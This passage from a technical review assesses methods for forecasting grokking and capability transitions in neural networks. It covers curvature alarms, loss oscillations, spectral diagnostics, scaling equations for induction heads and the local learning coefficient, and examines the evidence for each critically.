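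For the command task, Xu fitted the lead as 0.149 × (grokking time)^1.18, with an R² of 0.99. This close fit is weak evidence that the alarm can forecast grokking, because an alarm that went off at step 1,000 in all 11 runs would have given nearly the same result, with an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of about 0.985. In two runs with the same learning rate, the alarm went off at step 1,500, but one network grokked 2,500 steps later and the other 14,500 steps later.

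One bracket run also shows how much the lead can depend on the definition of grokking. Its accuracy first passed 98% at step 900, the same step as the alarm, but then fluctuated and did not stay above 98% for three evaluations until step 11,900. Xu counts this as a lead of 11,000 steps, but it would be zero if grokking were defined as first passing 98%.

Xu's interventions are more informative. Adding noise that increased the curvature made networks grok about a third sooner on the command task and 40% sooner on the bracket task, while suppressing the associated part of the gradient delayed or prevented grokking. Curvature therefore probably matters for learning, but it may still be a poor predictor of grokking, because in Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic it also grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok.

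### Warnings from the loss and from other outputs

Some warning signs can be detected without looking inside the network. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for oscillations in the training loss over the first 400 steps. They removed the slow trend and measured the energy of what remained (the integral of its square). They compared this energy with validation accuracy at step 10,000 for many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The patterns of energy and accuracy across these combinations looked similar, so early oscillations may help predict whether a network will grok, though they don't predict when.

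I'm not sure how much the oscillations add to what the experimenter already knows. Learning rate and weight decay, which are known before training starts, affect both the oscillations and grokking. A stronger test would compare runs that have identical settings but differ in whether they grok. Also, a network that has not grokked by step 10,000 might still grok later.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, do count false alarms. They track the log-probabilities a network assigns to the right answers on 100 training examples. In each stretch of training, they fit a linear rule for how the distribution of these values changes, and a large error suggests that the network is changing in a new way. The test set contained 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

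| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error passes 5 times its baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 31% |
| Error passes 10 times its baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 40% |
| Error passes 20 times its baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 40% |

The middle rule gave a median lead of 1,068 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from 142 to 2,426. Since 29% of the runs grokked anyway, an alarm raised the odds of grokking only a little. On another set of seeds, the same rule detected none of the runs that grokked. Wang and colleagues present the method as a way to find stretches of training worth examining, not as a general predictor. Versions based on hidden states never raised an alarm, though they think the method may be unsuited to data with so many dimensions.

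Hennick and Corlouer (2026) proposed another spectral warning sign, modelled on heat capacity in physics, and tested it on four kinds of transition. According to Howe, they report no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparison with simpler signals, so it's hard to say whether the warning sign would work as a forecast.

### Predicting from the training settings

Sometimes one can predict the timing before training starts. Aoyama and colleagues fitted an equation for the number of training steps before induction heads form in language models:

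steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

B is the number of text sequences in each batch and C is their length in tokens. For batches of 16 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, the equation gives about 2,800 steps. With batches of 512 sequences, it gives about 780. Predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

The equation is a strong alternative to forecasting from internal changes. It gives the same prediction for every run with the same settings, so it could not have ranked Howe's 30 networks. But the slowest of those networks took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest, while changes in batch size and sequence length can make the time many times longer or shorter. For induction, then, the settings explain most of the variation in timing, and internal changes help predict the rest. Internal changes would be more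 useful to someone training a new kind of model for which no such equation exists.

Another approach is to forecast from weaker models. Barez and colleagues describe work by Snell and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned small models on a target task and measured how much earlier the ability appeared. From this they could predict whether it would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. The method predicts which models will have an ability, not when it will appear during a training run.

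### The local learning coefficient

The *local learning coefficient*, or LLC, is appealing as a general warning because nobody needs to know the relevant circuit in advance. It measures how many ways the weights can change without making the loss much worse. Near a minimum, take all the weights whose loss is within δ of the lowest value. As δ shrinks, the volume of this region falls roughly as δ^C, and the exponent C is the LLC. (Papers on the subject write λ for C.)

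With two weights and a loss of a² + b², the region is a disc of area πδ, so C = 1. In the two-weight network from the start of this report, with loss ½(s − ab)², the solutions form a curve. The region around any part of this curve is a strip whose width is proportional to √δ, so C = ½. A lower C means that more nearby weight settings work almost equally well, and the solution is simpler in this sense.

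For large networks, researchers estimate C by letting the weights wander near their current values and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

C ≈ nβ (average loss nearby − current loss)

Here n is the number of training examples, and β controls how strongly the wandering favours low loss.

The LLC comes from *singular learning theory*, which describes how a Bayesian learner chooses between solutions. Each region of weight space has a *free energy*, and as n grows, it is approximately

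F = nL + C ln n

where L is the lowest loss in the region. The learner puts most of its belief in the region with the lowest F. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and an LLC 10 higher. With few examples, the simple solution has the lower free energy. At about 9,100 examples, the advantage in loss, 0.01n, overtakes the penalty, 10 ln n, and the learner switches to the complex solution quite suddenly.

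This explains how a sudden transition can occur as the number of examples changes, but in grokking that number is fixed. The formula also contains no training time, so it can't predict t_int or t_out. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. If a memorising and a general solution both have almost no training loss, the theory favours the one with the lower LLC, but when gradient descent moves from one to the other is a separate question.

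Formulas have been derived for the local learning coefficient (LLC) in networks whose hidden units square their inputs. For addition modulo 53 with 1,024 hidden units, these give an LLC of at most about 27,000 for memorising and about 81,000 for the general solution, but this explanation needs the general solution to have the lower LLC. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen, and a trained network may use far fewer distinct units than it has.

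Their experiments fit the explanation better. Over 100 seeds, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then declined while validation accuracy climbed, even though the estimate used only training data. The peak came before the main rise in accuracy, so it might give useful advance warning. But Cullen and colleagues did not measure the lead time, and an observer can recognise a peak only after the curve has turned down. The trace of the loss's second-derivative matrix, an ordinary measure of curvature, peaked at about the same time.

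In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the LLC to divide training into stages. For one of their models, a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters, they smoothed the LLC curve and put a boundary wherever its slope was nearly zero.

| Steps | What the language model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which |
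| 900–6,500 | Common phrases, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, and learning from context |

The stages "roughly coincided" with these changes, as one would expect from a measure that describes the current weights. When the network reorganises, the number of harmless ways to change its weights changes too. The method also currently works only in retrospect, because finding the boundaries requires the curve on both sides of them.

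The LLC can change without a model gaining a new ability. In a second model, which learned regression from examples in its input, the LLC fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000. During that time the model continued to improve slightly on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, as many of the weights in its normalisation layers went to zero.

Hoogland and colleagues did find an early internal change in the language model, though by a different measure. In the second stage, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same directions, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed measurably. The researchers knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished circuit.

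The most direct attempt to connect free energy with timing has given weak results. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) proposed that the time from memorising to grokking depends exponentially on the change in free energy, as reaction rates do in chemistry. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The relationship had the expected direction but explained little of the variation in timing. In a second experiment, on tiny networks that go through several transitions, even the direction depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions. The calculation also needs the LLC after grokking, so it could not forecast grokking even if the relationship were stronger.
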